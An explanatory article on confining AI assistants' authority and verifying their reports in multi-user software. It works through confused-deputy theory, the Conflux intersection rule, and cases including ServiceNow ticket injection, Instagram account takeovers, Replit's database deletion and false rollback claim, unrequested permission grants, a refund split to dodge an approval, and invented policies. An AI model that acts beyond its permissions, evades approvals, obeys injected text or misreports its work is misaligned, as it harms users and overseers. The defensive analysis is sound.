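# Keeping an AI assistant in multi-user software within its permissions and truthful about what has happened

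## What an assistant may do, and what counts as a confirmed event

Multi-user software, such as customer databases, shared calendars and code repositories, increasingly includes an AI assistant. The assistant is a large language model connected to software that can look up data and carry out actions. The model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. A user types a request in everyday language, and the assistant reads the records it needs, calls the product's functions, and reports what it has done.

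An assistant can do something that the person making the request wasn't permitted to do, or report something that never happened. Both problems predate language models. Security researchers wrote about the first in the 1970s, and network designers wrote about a version of the second in the early 1980s. With an assistant, both depend on whether the surrounding software treats the model's output as a proposal to check or as a fact.

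### From request to reply

In an invented example, a company keeps its customer records in a software product. Ava may read the records, edit them and issue refunds. Her colleague Ben may only read and edit them. An outside sender has no permissions, but he can email the company's support address, and the product files his emails where the assistant will read them.

| | Read records | Edit records | Issue refunds |
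|---|---|---|---|
| Ava | yes | yes | yes |
| Ben | yes | yes | no |
| Outside sender | no | no | no |

Suppose Ava asks the assistant to refund a customer whose order arrived broken.

1. The product sends the model Ava's message, the developers' standing instructions and a description of each function ("tool") that the model can request.
2. The model writes a tool call, a structured request that names a function and its arguments, here a lookup of order 118.
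3. The product's own code executes the call.
4. The code sends the result back to the model along with everything that went before. The model may now write a further call, this time for the refund, and the loop repeats.
5. The model writes a reply to Ava.

OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* describes the same sequence with a weather lookup. The application runs the code and returns a temperature of 25 degrees, and the model then writes that it is 25C in Paris. The model has no direct connection to the weather service or, in Ava's case, to the payment system. Until step 3 a refund is only text, so ordinary code outside the model can check permissions at that point and allow or refuse each tool call, whatever the model wrote. By default, nothing checks the reply in step 5 against the data that came back.

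Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, write one turn of the loop as

a_t ~ f( · | p, Tr_{t−1}, M_t )

The model f randomly samples the action a at step t, given the user's prompt p, the trajectory Tr of earlier actions and their results, and the memory M that persists between sessions. Whether the action was authorised also depends on three things that do not directly affect the sampling: the state of the outside systems, the set of sources that are currently logged in, and a graph of who may access what. Identically worded requests to delete the file with ID 13 can therefore be routine cleanup in one run and sabotage in another.

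### One stream of text

Ava's request, the developers' instructions and the customer's email reach the model as a single sequence. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt (2026) point out in *Conflux* that the same sentence from two different authors looks identical to the model. An email may open with "From: Ava" or contain a paragraph in the style of a system notice, but anyone could have typed either. The product can identify Ava because it authenticated her (verified her identity) when she logged in and recorded this in its session records.

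This allows prompt injection, in which the model reads text as data and then follows it as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (David C, 2025), written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's tool that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in his CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve him for interview, and the model approves him.

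SQL injection looks similar. An attacker types a fragment of a database command into a form field, and the database runs it. Parameterised queries prevent this by guaranteeing that the database engine never interprets the user's value as a command. David C argues that language models allow no such cure, because they predict the next token without separating instructions from data internally. Developers can lower the odds of an injection by training a model to prioritise certain instructions or by marking untrusted passages, but he thinks it quite possible that nothing will ever reduce those odds to zero.

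A product also cannot simply forbid the model to take direction from what it reads, because some of that direction is useful. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that a developer has asked to summarise an issue on GitLab, a site for managing code. The agent finds that the issue depends on another one and decides to summarise both, a welcome change of task prompted by text in the data. The paper distinguishes such a change from an attack by how far the task changes and who wrote the text that caused it. Identifying who wrote the text requires provenance, a record of which principals wrote or influenced a piece of information, and the paper notes that agents' instructions are hard to trace in this way.

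### Principals, permissions and escalation

"Principal" is an old term. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, use it for the entity that receives authorisations in a computer system, and hence for the unit of accountability. In shared software a principal is a person, organisation or program whose identity the system knows and to which it attaches permissions. Ava and Ben are principals, the product can treat the outside sender as one whose row is empty, and the assistant becomes one too if it has an account of its own. A permission is a recorded rule that a given principal may perform a given action on a given resource. Authority is what a principal is entitled to do or decide according to those records, regardless of what anyone claims in conversation. (Much of the older security literature uses "authority" more loosely, for the plain ability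 to reach a resource.)

In the textbook sense summarised in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026), privilege escalation usually involves a bug. For example, a user of a shared Unix machine exploits a flaw to reach another user's files (horizontal escalation) or to control the whole machine (vertical escalation). An assistant makes escalation possible even when the access rules have no flaw, so the term needs a wider definition: any action that a system performs for, or under the influence of, a principal who had no permission to perform it. In Buckley and Schroeder de Witt's formal version, an action a at time t escalates privilege if at least one principal u influenced it and the permission relation P_t(u, a) is false.

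In the paper's example, Ava asks an agent to update a customer record with a status taken from a report by Ben. Both influenced the edit and both have permission to make it, so there is no escalation. But the definition is strict enough to count some ordinary support work as escalation. If a customer's email supplies the order number for a refund that Ava requests, the customer has influenced the refund without having permission to issue one. Any rule for combining several people's permissions has to deal with such cases.

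### The compiler that overwrote the billing file

In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) tells a story about how a program with no obvious bug comes to misuse its permissions. He calls the story nearly true and sets it about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code for the machine, in a directory called SYSX. Users running it could name a file to receive optional debugging output. The engineers later made the compiler collect statistics on which language features people used and write them to a file called (SYSX)STAT. To allow this, they gave it a "home files license", a standing permission to write files in its home directory, SYSX. The billing records, (SYSX)BILL, were in the same directory. A user learned that name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output.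 The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which opened the file because the compiler had the license, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

Hardy considers three obvious repairs and finds a problem with each. The compiler could refuse names in other directories, but people had good reasons to send output there. It could refuse names in SYSX, but someone with legitimate access to SYSX might want output there. It could refuse (SYSX)BILL, but other files were sensitive too, and someone would have to amend the compiler whenever a new one appeared. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct until the compiler received its license. Hardy explains that the compiler then ran with authority from two sources, the user who invoked it and its own license, and had no way to specify which to use for each file. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose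 between the two, but some applications soon needed more than two.

A confused deputy is a program with wide permissions that a less privileged party causes to use them on its behalf. The assistant can become one just as the compiler did. Its developers give it an account that can read, edit and refund, since it must do all three for Ava. When Ben asks it for a refund, the payment service receives a request from the assistant's account, finds that this account may issue refunds, and pays. No software checks what Ben may do. Reducing the account's permissions would not help as long as Ava's work requires refunds. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) makes the same point about the compiler, which had only the access it should have had but used it for the wrong purpose.

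An assistant is a more dangerous deputy than the Tymshare program, whose user controlled only one file name. Text that reaches a model can change which tool it calls, for whom and for how much. David C describes language models as "inherently confusable" and advises designers to assume the worst case, that an attacker can directly use every tool the model can call. Telling the model to check permissions itself does little to change this. Christodorescu and colleagues observe that a gatekeeper that refuses 99% of unauthorised requests still leaves 1% for an attacker to find.

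Hardy's remedy was to hold permissions as capabilities. A capability is an unforgeable reference that both identifies a resource and carries the permission to use it. With capabilities, the compiler would have held one for STAT and received another from the user for the debugging output, and a user without access to BILL would have had no capability for it to pass on. In the table for Ava, Ben and the sender, each row lists one principal's capabilities, and each column is an access control list, which names the principals who may use one function. Miller and colleagues argue that the two are equivalent as records of permissions but not in practice. Under an access list, a program names a resource and the system looks up whether that program may use it. They call such authority ambient because the program exercises it without selecting it. Rajani, Garg and Rezk, in *On access control, capabilities,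 their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, later proved in a formal setting that the two approaches differ fundamentally. Miller and colleagues concede, however, that a program can still be a confused deputy if it handles each request by trying every capability it holds.

Capabilities would do a good deal to limit what Ben can get the assistant to do, but less to limit what an outside sender can. If Ben's session gives the assistant only the capabilities to read and edit, the assistant can't issue a refund, however he words his request. But when Ava asks for a summary of a customer's email, her session may give the assistant her refund capability while it is reading a stranger's text.

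### Four failures

The outside sender writes that he is the company's new finance director and that order 118 needs a refund today, to a different card. Ava asks the assistant to deal with the morning's mail. The assistant believes the title is real and issues the refund from her session. The product records who holds which role, and the sender is not in that record, but no software checked it.

Ben has forty refunds to clear while Ava is on holiday, but the payment tool blocks him. Only an administrator may change roles, but the assistant can call the function that changes them, so it adds Ben to the refund group and carries on. No one attacked the system, and Ben may not have asked for the change. The damage lasts longer than a single wrong payment, because every later refund by Ben will pass a check against a record that the assistant altered.

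Refunds above £500 need an approval, which is an entitled person's recorded consent to one specific action. Ava asks the assistant to refund £900, the control stops the call, and the assistant sends two refunds of £450 instead. Ava may issue refunds, and each £450 call is allowed on its own, but she had no permission to refund £900 without a second person's consent. Siu and colleagues list this among the difficulties specific to agents, which break a goal into steps that can each be safe but together amount to a violation.

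In the last scene, Ava asks for a refund of £40 and the payment service returns an error. The assistant replies that it has paid the refund, Ava tells the customer, and the customer waits for the money. Nobody exceeded a permission, but the assistant reported a false success, which is a claim that a task is complete when the system's state shows it is not. An overclaim is a similar error, in which the assistant reports work that its own log shows it did not do. For example, it may say it compared the last three invoices when the log shows that it never looked up an invoice.

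### Claimed, attempted, confirmed

A refund is claimed when a person or a model has stated that it took place. It is attempted when the log shows that the product sent the request. It is confirmed when the system of record or another named independent source shows it. The system of record is the database or service whose state determines whether the refund took place. In Ava's case, the assistant's sentence is the claim, the tool call in the log is the attempt, and the payment ledger has no entry confirming the refund.

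A successful tool call does not always confirm that the requested action happened. Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984) explain why in *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*. The ARPANET, the research network that preceded the internet, returned an acknowledgement for every message it delivered. These acknowledgements were never very helpful to applications, because the receiving computer could crash after the message arrived but before acting on it. Only the target application can confirm that the message was acted on. Similarly, when a payment tool returns "accepted", the request may only have joined a queue.

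Saltzer and colleagues also describe a network at M.I.T. that checked every packet on each hop between gateways. Programmers assumed this made transmission reliable. But the checks didn't cover copying within a gateway's own memory, and one faulty gateway swapped a pair of bytes there about once in every million bytes. Over time it corrupted source files of an operating system, and the owners had to compare the files with old printed listings by hand. In the paper's remedy, the receiving computer reads the file back from its own disk, recomputes a checksum (a short number derived from the contents) and returns it to the sender, which declares the transfer complete only if the checksum matches its own. An assistant can do the equivalent by reading the ledger after the refund call and before replying.

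Reading the ledger also keeps the assistant from reporting that a refund failed when it went through. If the connection drops just after the call, the refund may have gone through with only the answer lost. The assistant then has no basis for saying either that the refund failed or that it was paid, and a second attempt may pay the customer twice. Saltzer and colleagues note that the network treats a retry after a lost acknowledgement as a new message, so only the application can recognise the duplicate. A working product needs more than three states, at least to cover refunds that are still pending.

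People's statements need the same treatment as the model's. If Ben writes that Ava approved a refund yesterday, the approval is so far only claimed. If Ben asked Ava for approval and she never answered, his request is an attempt. The approval is confirmed once the product's own records show that Ava consented to that refund for that amount.

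## Incidents in released products

The first failure in the refund example, where an outsider claims a status he doesn't have and no software checks the claim, happened on a large scale at Instagram in the spring of 2026. The case is better documented than most because Meta, Instagram's owner, described it in formal notices to state attorneys general.

### Instagram's account recovery

In March 2026 Meta announced AI support for every Facebook and Instagram account. The assistant could reset passwords and do other account maintenance, as 404 Media reported in *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, and Meta promised "Solutions, not just suggestions" on the product page. Users had reason to want this. A security blog quoted by Krebs on Security (2026) complained that recovering a locked account could take weeks of back-and-forth with an automated ticketing system.

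At the end of May, hackers circulated videos on Telegram in which they took over accounts by talking to the assistant. According to the reporters, who relied largely on those videos, a hacker asked the assistant to link somebody else's account to an email address that the hacker controlled. The assistant sent a one-time code to that address, and the hacker used it to set a new password. Around the same time, intruders took over the accounts of the Obama White House, the Chief Master Sergeant of the U.S. Space Force and the retailer Sephora, and briefly filled the first two with pro-Iranian images. The hackers also claimed to have seized short account names with an alleged resale value of more than half a million dollars.

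In its *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter of 5 June to Nebraska's attorney general, Meta says the High Touch Support tool "worked properly and functioned as intended" and blames a bug in a separate code path. That code should have compared the address the requester supplied with the one on the account. When the two differed, the system sent a password reset link to the supplied address instead of rejecting the request.

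In one account, the assistant attached an address to the account and sent a code, while in the other, the system sent a link to an address it had never associated with the account. Meta has the source code and the logs, but also an interest in how the incident is perceived. In both versions, a stranger supplied the address and no software compared it with the one on record. If Meta is right, the model turned a request in ordinary language into a proposed action, as its designers intended, and the conventional code behind it failed to block that action.

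"Tricked" is therefore a slightly misleading word for what happened to the chatbot, since a plain request was enough. *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* (Whittaker, 2026) uses the word while quoting Meta's explanation in full. In an interview with Krebs on Security, threat researcher Ian Goldin compared such bots to human support staff, whom callers can also talk into handing over an account. His comparison fits the reporters' version better than Meta's. A more suspicious model might have turned some strangers away, but the code still wouldn't have compared the addresses for those with a believable story. "Functioned as intended" is still a weak defence, because Meta had intended the assistant to start password resets and had connected it to a path without a working check.

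Stack Overflow's *AI agents expose the security checks you never actually wrote* (2026) includes a Python version of the missing check. Before the function adds a recovery address, it tests whether the logged-in principal owns the account, and it stops if not. Nothing typed into the chat can change the result. This would work well for Ava and Ben but less well for account recovery, because people who need to recover an account usually can't log in and so have no session to test.

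Meta plans to fix this by checking the address against the one on file. That suits locked-out users better, because the link then goes to the owner no matter who asked for it. It doesn't help owners who have also lost their email account, and relinking a lost address was one of the jobs Meta gave the assistant, according to the blog that Krebs on Security quotes. For those users, the product needs some other proof of ownership, which a conversation with the assistant can't provide.

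Meta's filing in the Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists 20,225 people affected, including 30 in Maine. It dates the breach to 17 April 2026 and its discovery to 31 May. Whittaker, who first reported the filing, wrote that Meta had notified "at least" that many people. In its letter to Nebraska, which concerns 37 users there, Meta calls its count an upper bound. The count covers users whose password the tool had reset, who had no two-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login), and whose accounts an intruder had probably entered. It is an upper bound because some of those users may have been recovering their own accounts.

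However, the figure may understate how often the check failed, because it leaves out accounts for which a stranger received a reset link but two-factor authentication then prevented the login. The hackers said their method didn't work on accounts with this protection, and according to Krebs on Security, even a code sent by text message would probably have stopped them. So a second control, separate from the assistant, limited the damage, but only for users who had switched it on.

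Meta disabled the tool on the day it discovered the problem, removed the faulty path from production and cancelled all the reset links it had generated. It then required affected users to pass a security checkpoint and choose new passwords. It promised to repair the address check before relaunching the tool, and began reviewing similar recovery flows on its other platforms. When Meta launched the assistant in March, it said that it was rigorously testing these systems, as Help Net Security noted in *Hackers used Meta’s AI support system to hijack over 20,000 Instagram accounts*. Testing a reset request to an unknown address would have revealed this bug, and thinking of that test required no knowledge of language models.

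### A ticket that recruited other agents

ServiceNow's Now Assist agents read and act on the support tickets and similar records that companies keep in its software. In 2025, Aaron Costello, then chief of security research at the security firm AppOmni, found that text in a ticket could redirect an agent that read it and lead that agent to enlist more powerful ones. Checking who was logged in would not have prevented this.

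When an agent in ServiceNow's Now Assist can't finish a task alone, a component called the orchestrator searches for another suitable agent on the same team. This discovery depends on three settings, all on by default: the language model must support it, the agents must be on the same team, and each agent must be "discoverable". The software put agents on the same team whenever a customer deployed them to the same chat channel, often without the customer realising it.

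Costello deployed two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents where only an administrator could use them. One categorised tickets, and the other could read, create and change records. He also created a low-privileged user who could open tickets but not read other people's. As this user, he wrote a ticket whose description contained instructions for any agent that read it. When the administrator asked the first agent to deal with the ticket, the second agent copied the contents of a confidential ticket into the user's ticket, where the user could read them. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. With more elaborate text, Costello got an agent to give a user the administrator role, and where outgoing email was enabled, he could use it to send data outside the company.

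ServiceNow's access rules did stop the low-privileged user from opening the confidential ticket himself. But the agents ran with the permissions of the person who had started the interaction, in this case an administrator who was entitled to do everything they did. Ava's summary of a stranger's email carries the same risk, because the reader has more rights than the email's writer. By Buckley and Schroeder de Witt's definition, the copying in ServiceNow was an escalation, because the low-privileged user influenced it through his own ticket and had no permission for it. To apply that definition, the platform would have had to know where each field an agent read came from and use that information when checking the next tool call.

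When Costello reported the behaviour, ServiceNow replied that it was intended and clarified its documentation. Costello told The Hacker News, for *ServiceNow AI Agents Can Be Tricked* (2025), that it "isn't a bug in the AI" but expected behaviour under certain default options, which he found alarming. The disagreement is mainly about who should make the product safe. ServiceNow can fairly say that customers can change every setting involved. But a customer who accepts the defaults gives people who write tickets some influence over an administrator's agents, and is unlikely to know it.

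Costello recommends supervised mode for any tool that changes records or sends email, so that a person reviews each action before it happens. He says the attacks succeed only if the tools run autonomously. ServiceNow also has a system setting, off by default, that overrides supervision for any agent with at least one autonomous tool, and he advises customers to check that it is still off. He would also split agents into small teams, each with only the agents needed for one kind of task, though he concedes that this reduces the damage from injections and does not prevent them.

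AppOmni sells a monitoring product for these agents, and Costello's article advertises it, so the article may exaggerate how urgent the problem is. There is less reason to doubt that the test worked, since ServiceNow confirmed the behaviour. Costello ran the attack on a system he had configured himself, and he names no customer who suffered one.

### Advice that opened Meta's data to its own staff

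In March 2026 an assistant contributed to a breach at Meta, though it changed no permissions itself. The Information, citing internal messages and an incident report, reported that a Meta engineer had used an in-house agent to analyse a colleague's technical question on an internal forum. The agent posted its answer there without the engineer's approval. An employee followed the advice, which was partly wrong. For almost two hours, engineers without authorisation could see large amounts of company and user data, according to Landymore's *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta*. Meta classed the incident as SEV1, its second-highest severity level.

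Meta confirmed the incident but disputed how to describe it. A spokesperson said that nobody had mishandled user data and that the agent "took no action aside from providing a response to a question". A footer marked the post as coming from a bot, and the employee who dealt with it had shown in a reply that they knew this. The spokesperson said the incident would not have happened if the engineer who acted on the advice had known better or made other checks. The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* also mentions the AI label and adds that Meta had no evidence that anyone exploited the access.

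Posting to a forum is an action, though, and the engineer hadn't approved this one. A permission check on the posting tool, or a required approval, would have kept the answer in the engineer's own window, where somebody might have read it before a colleague relied on it. This control would have been modest, since the engineer might well have approved the post anyway. The larger gap came later, when one person could expose that much data by relying on a forum answer. Meta's defence depends on the claim that the agent only proposed something and an employee took it as fact. If so, labelling the text as AI-generated was not enough to get it checked. In the remarks Landymore quotes, the spokesperson mentions no change to the agent or to the way staff open data to colleagues.

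### The assistant that tried to grant access

In the refund example's second failure, the assistant changed Ben's role so that he could finish his work. Vivek Vuppala, who builds AI products for companies, describes a similar case in Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*. His team was testing an enterprise assistant that was meant to file data access requests. A tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was out and that the deadline was the next day. Within seconds, the assistant skipped the request and tried to call the function that changes permissions. Nobody had told it to, and the tester was not attacking it.

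This is a single first-person account of a test, and Vuppala doesn't name the product or say whether the attempt succeeded. He also tells a story about an invented employee, Emily, in which the application refuses the same attempt because the caller is an assistant and not an administrator. This story illustrates the design he recommends, but a reader could easily mistake it for the result of the test.

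The account is useful mainly for what it adds about detection. The quick way to make such an assistant work in a demonstration is to connect it through a shared administrator account. Any permission it grants then looks legitimate because an administrator's account made the change, and the log contains the name of a service account instead of Emily's. If someone later asks why she can see the data, no record shows who wanted her to have access or who, if anyone, approved it. Unlike an Instagram owner who has lost an account, an employee who has gained access to a dashboard they shouldn't see probably won't notice and complain.

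In Vuppala's design, the assistant's own connection can check access but not change it. A separate service holds the credential for changes and acts on the approved request in the workflow's records, regardless of what the assistant has written. Before making the change, the service also checks that the employee is still eligible and that the approver still has authority over the dashboard. A missing licence can still block the employee after the approved permission is in place, so the assistant must check what her account can actually open before it announces success. If it can't find out, it tells her that the access is unverified.

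He suggests running Emily's request three times before releasing such a product. In the first run, the approver consents, and the tester confirms that Emily's account can open the dashboard. In the second, the assistant tries to grant access directly, and her permissions should not change. In the third, the connection fails after the system has saved the request but before the assistant has received the tracking number. The assistant retries, and there should still be only one request. All three runs start from the same valid login, which should not by itself change what Emily can see.

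### Policies that did not exist

An assistant that can't change any records can still commit its owner to something by stating a rule that nobody with authority made. After a grandmother's death in November 2022, Jake Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The airline offered reduced bereavement fares, and its chatbot said that a customer who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. The reply linked to a page on the same site where the airline stated that the policy did not apply after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets at full price, applied within the 90 days, and exchanged emails with the airline for months. In February 2023 an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said that the company had noted the issue so that it could update the chatbot, but the airline still didn't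 pay.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including its chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission" because it treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He found that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the company was responsible for everything there. The airline also argued that the correct rule was available on the linked page. Rivers replied that it had not explained why customers should check one part of its website against another, or how they would know which part was accurate. He ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02, including $650.88 in damages, with the rest for interest and fees.

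The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay for negligent misrepresentation. The airline had failed to take reasonable care that its chatbot's statements were accurate, and Moffatt had reasonably relied on one and lost money. The tribunal did not decide that the chatbot had made a new refund policy. Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of software it used. The chatbot may not have been a language model, so the case is weak evidence about what language models do. It is much better evidence about who pays when a company puts its name to an unchecked answer, though it was only one small claim in one province. The missing check was to compare the reply with the airline's own policy page, which the reply linked to.

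In 2025 a support bot at Cursor, which makes an AI tool for programmers, invented a policy to explain why customers were being logged out when they switched between devices. Those who asked for help received an email from "Sam" saying this was "expected behavior" under a new login policy. Fortune reported that there was no such policy and that Sam was a bot. Users spread the news on Reddit and Hacker News, and some said they were cancelling their subscriptions.

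Michael Truell, one of Cursor's founders, wrote on Reddit that the company had no such policy and that customers were free to use Cursor on several machines. According to eWeek, he later explained that a security update had caused the logouts. The bot was therefore wrong about both the policy and the cause. Customers could not have discovered either error from the email, which carried a human name and matched what they saw on screen. Only people at the company could have contradicted it. Allowing the bot to state only policies on a current list would have prevented the first error. Correcting the second required someone to find out why the logouts were happening, and until then an honest reply would have been that support didn't know.

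### Replit's deleted database

Replit lets people build software by describing it to an AI agent. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, an investor who was trying it out in public, reported that the agent had deleted his company's production database, which held its live data. He had declared a code freeze, meaning nothing was to be changed. According to SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025), which draws on his screenshots, the agent also had written directions to show all proposed changes before making them.

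The freeze and the directions were only text that the model read, and neither took away its ability to write to the live database. Software enforced the £500 limit in the refund example, but not the freeze. An agent also ignored an instruction from Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta. She had given it control of her computer, and it kept deleting her emails after she told it to stop.

The agent then falsely told Lemkin that a rollback, which restores an earlier state, would not work in this case. He tried anyway and recovered the data, as Fortune (2025) reported. He thought that the agent had either made up its answer or not known what recovery options it had. According to text quoted in The Stack, Replit's rollback function covers database changes as well as code edits, so the agent could have looked this up. This was a false report of failure rather than of success, and a more trusting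 customer might have given up on data that he could still restore.

The agent also wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking", called the deletion a catastrophic failure of judgment, and rated it 95 out of 100 on a scale of data catastrophes, as Tom's Hardware reported in *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*. Several headlines repeated this as an admission. It is the same kind of text as the statement about the rollback, and the same model produced both in the same session. The missing database confirmed the deletion, but no independent evidence supports the agent's explanation that it panicked.

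Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and offered Lemkin a refund. The company began automatically separating development databases from production databases, so that an agent working on a program could no longer reach the live data, and improved its rollback system. It also announced a planning-only mode in which users can talk to the agent without risk to their live code. These are the right kind of fix for the deletion because they change what the agent can do and don't depend on its obedience. They don't address the agent's false statement about the rollback, and an agent in planning-only mode could still make one like it.

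### Apple's news summaries

In late 2024 Apple introduced an iPhone feature that used a language model to condense several notifications from one app into a line or two, without a user request or a tool call. In December the BBC complained to Apple about a summary of its news alerts. According to the summary, Luigi Mangione, the man accused of murdering the insurance executive Brian Thompson, had shot himself, which was false and which the BBC had not reported. A summary of alerts from the *New York Times* contained the false claim that Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, had been arrested, when the International Criminal Court had issued a warrant for him.

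In January 2025, a summary of a BBC alert about Luke Littler's semi-final appeared on people's phones and wrongly described him as the world darts champion before he had played the final. He won the final a day later, so a check against later news would have missed the error. Comparing the summary with the alert itself would have revealed it immediately.

The summaries appeared under the publisher's name and icon, so a reader would naturally take a false report for the BBC's own words. Apple first promised an update to make clearer which text was a summary. Later in January it suspended summaries for news and entertainment apps, which stopped the false news summaries, and put the remaining summaries in italics. The italics help only readers who know what they mean, and Meta's experience with its labelled forum post suggests that even a plain label may not make people check.

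### What case reports can establish

One documented case is enough to prove that a failure can happen, and sometimes to identify the missing check. How reliably it identifies the check depends on who had access to the system. Meta described the fault in its own recovery code, and Costello could repeat his attack on ServiceNow's agents and watch each step. Lemkin could photograph his screen, while Vuppala's readers have only his account. Outsiders who see only the conversation tend to explain the failure by what the model wrote, as in the first reports about Instagram. Meta later attributed that failure, in a letter, to a few lines of ordinary code.

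None of the cases shows how often assistants fail. Meta has published how many accounts strangers may have taken over, but not how many people used the recovery tool legitimately in the same six weeks. Human support workers also reset passwords for impostors and misremember refund rules, but the reports don't compare the assistants with the staff who did this work before.

The cases that become public are also an unrepresentative sample. Instagram's came out because hackers defaced famous accounts and boasted about it, ServiceNow's because a security firm went looking for flaws, and Air Canada's because one customer pursued a claim of $880. Errors that benefit somebody, such as an unearned permission, or that nobody checks, such as a false report of finished work, are less likely to become public. The list above therefore doesn't show that takeovers are more common than unnoticed changes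 of access. Estimating frequency requires studies that count successes as well as failures, such as the laboratory study of agents serving several people and the experiments that measure false completion reports.

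## What can be proved about confining an assistant's authority

A proof can cover anything a model might write, even if an attacker dictates every word, provided that the surrounding software meets certain assumptions. Incident reports and tests cover only what assistants and attackers have done so far. Conflux, a design by Buckley and Schroeder de Witt, is the most direct attempt at such a proof for multi-user software. It is based on their definition of privilege escalation, under which an action counts as escalation if anyone who influenced it lacked permission to perform it. Conflux therefore works out who influenced an action and looks up what those people may do, rather than trying to recognise malicious text.

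### The intersection rule

Conflux checks each action with an outside effect, such as an edit or a refund, just before it happens. The check first assembles the set of principals whose information reached the action. The set includes the author of everything the model has read in the current run, and anyone who supplied an argument that matters for permission, such as the account to pay. The action goes ahead only if every principal in the set may perform it. If Perm(u) stands for the actions that principal u may perform, the actions open to a set X are

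Permitted(X) = ⋂ Perm(u), taken over every u in X

For Ava and Ben together, this gives {edit, refund} ∩ {edit} = {edit}. The outside sender's set is empty, so its intersection with any other set is also empty. These sets omit reading because Conflux has separate rules for who may read what.

| Whose text has reached the model | Edit records | Issue refunds |
|---|---|---|
| Ava | yes | yes |
| Ben | yes | no |
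| Ava and Ben | yes | no |
| Ava and the outside sender | no | no |

When the outside sender poses as the finance director, both he and Ava are in the set, so the check refuses the refund whether or not the model treated the title as genuine. A filter for malicious text would find nothing when the assistant tries to add Ben to the refund group, but the check refuses that change too, because Ben influenced it and may not alter roles.

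No other safe rule that uses only the recorded set and the company's permissions can allow more. If a rule allows an action outside the intersection, somebody in the set lacks permission for it, which is escalation by definition. Anyone who finds the rule too strict therefore has to record influence more precisely, change the permissions, or accept a different definition of escalation.

### Why the text alone is not enough

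Suppose Ava asks the assistant to carry out the instructions in a document, which are to issue a refund on order 118. In one run Ava wrote the document, and in another the outside sender wrote one with exactly the same words. The model receives the same text and the same request both times. If a defence has only this information and is deterministic (it always gives the same answer to the same input), it must treat the two runs alike. It will either permit an unauthorised refund in the second run or block Ava's own instruction in the first.

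Buckley and Schroeder de Witt's argument shows that a defence with only the text and the request can't block every unauthorised action and still permit the authorised ones. They conclude that no such defence can guarantee that it never admits an unauthorised action. Taken literally, this is too strong, because a defence that refuses everything never admits one, as they later point out. Randomising the defence doesn't help, since it would permit both refunds with the same probability. Training the model further doesn't help either, because the text doesn't contain the missing fact, which is who wrote the document.

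A counterpart proof shows that permissions alone can't determine which permitted action a user wants. Ava may both edit records and issue refunds. If she asks for a correction to a customer's address, her permissions allow the edit, but they also allow a refund that she doesn't want. Another request from her, involving the same people, might call for the refund. Her permissions are the same in both cases, so something has to interpret what she wrote. Together, the proofs support having the model propose an action and ordinary code decide whether it may happen, using records that the model can't alter.

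### Reading more never permits more

If every member of X is also in Y, then Permitted(Y) is contained in Permitted(X). To prove this, take any action in Permitted(Y). Every principal in Y may perform it, including those in X, so it is also in Permitted(X). Adding a principal can therefore reduce the assistant's authority but never widen it.

An attacker who gets text in front of the model therefore gains no new powers, but he can take some away from the assistant. One email from a stranger can stop Ava's refund if the model reads it at the wrong moment. Biba's low-water mark, a rule from the 1970s, similarly lowers a program's trust level when it reads less trusted data. Conflux records the names of the people involved instead of a single trust level, so a colleague's text blocks only actions that colleague isn't allowed to take.

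The order of the assistant's steps then matters. Suppose Ava asks the assistant to refund order 118 and to summarise the morning's mail. If it reads the mail first, the strangers who wrote to her are in the set and the check blocks the refund. If it issues the refund first, only Ava is in the set and the refund goes through. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt call the choice of order "exposure planning". The assistant can also read the mail in an isolated branch, whose contents don't return to the part of the run that issues refunds.

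Their example involves two people, each with one document and one action that the other may not perform. If the assistant reads both documents at the start, it can perform neither action. They suggest reading the first document and performing the first action before reading the second document. Under their rule, this works only if the two halves run in separate branches, because otherwise the first person's text is still in the set when the assistant attempts the second action. Changing the order doesn't help if a single action needs both documents.

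### The theorem and its five assumptions

The theorem is that if five assumptions hold, no action that passes the check escalates privilege. The proof goes through a run one event at a time. Reading something adds its authors to the set and never removes anyone. Calling the model produces a proposal but adds no permission. An action executes only if everyone in the set is permitted to perform it, and by assumption the set contains everyone who influenced the action.

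This proof is short because the conclusion follows almost directly from its assumptions. It is mainly useful for listing what engineers have to get right.

1. Every action with an outside effect passes through the check. This fails if the assistant has another route to the same effect. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, report such a gap in one version of their own design, which sits as a proxy between an agent and its tools and so can't protect tools built into the agent.
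2. The records identify who supplied each input that influenced the action, including inputs that determined the choice of tool or recipient. Copying a passage into a new document is enough to break this.
3. The running code makes the same decision as the rule. By Meta's account of the Instagram takeovers, its system was supposed to compare two email addresses, and one code path did not.
4. The product executes exactly the action it checked, under permissions that are still current. An approver may withdraw consent in the moment between the check and the action.
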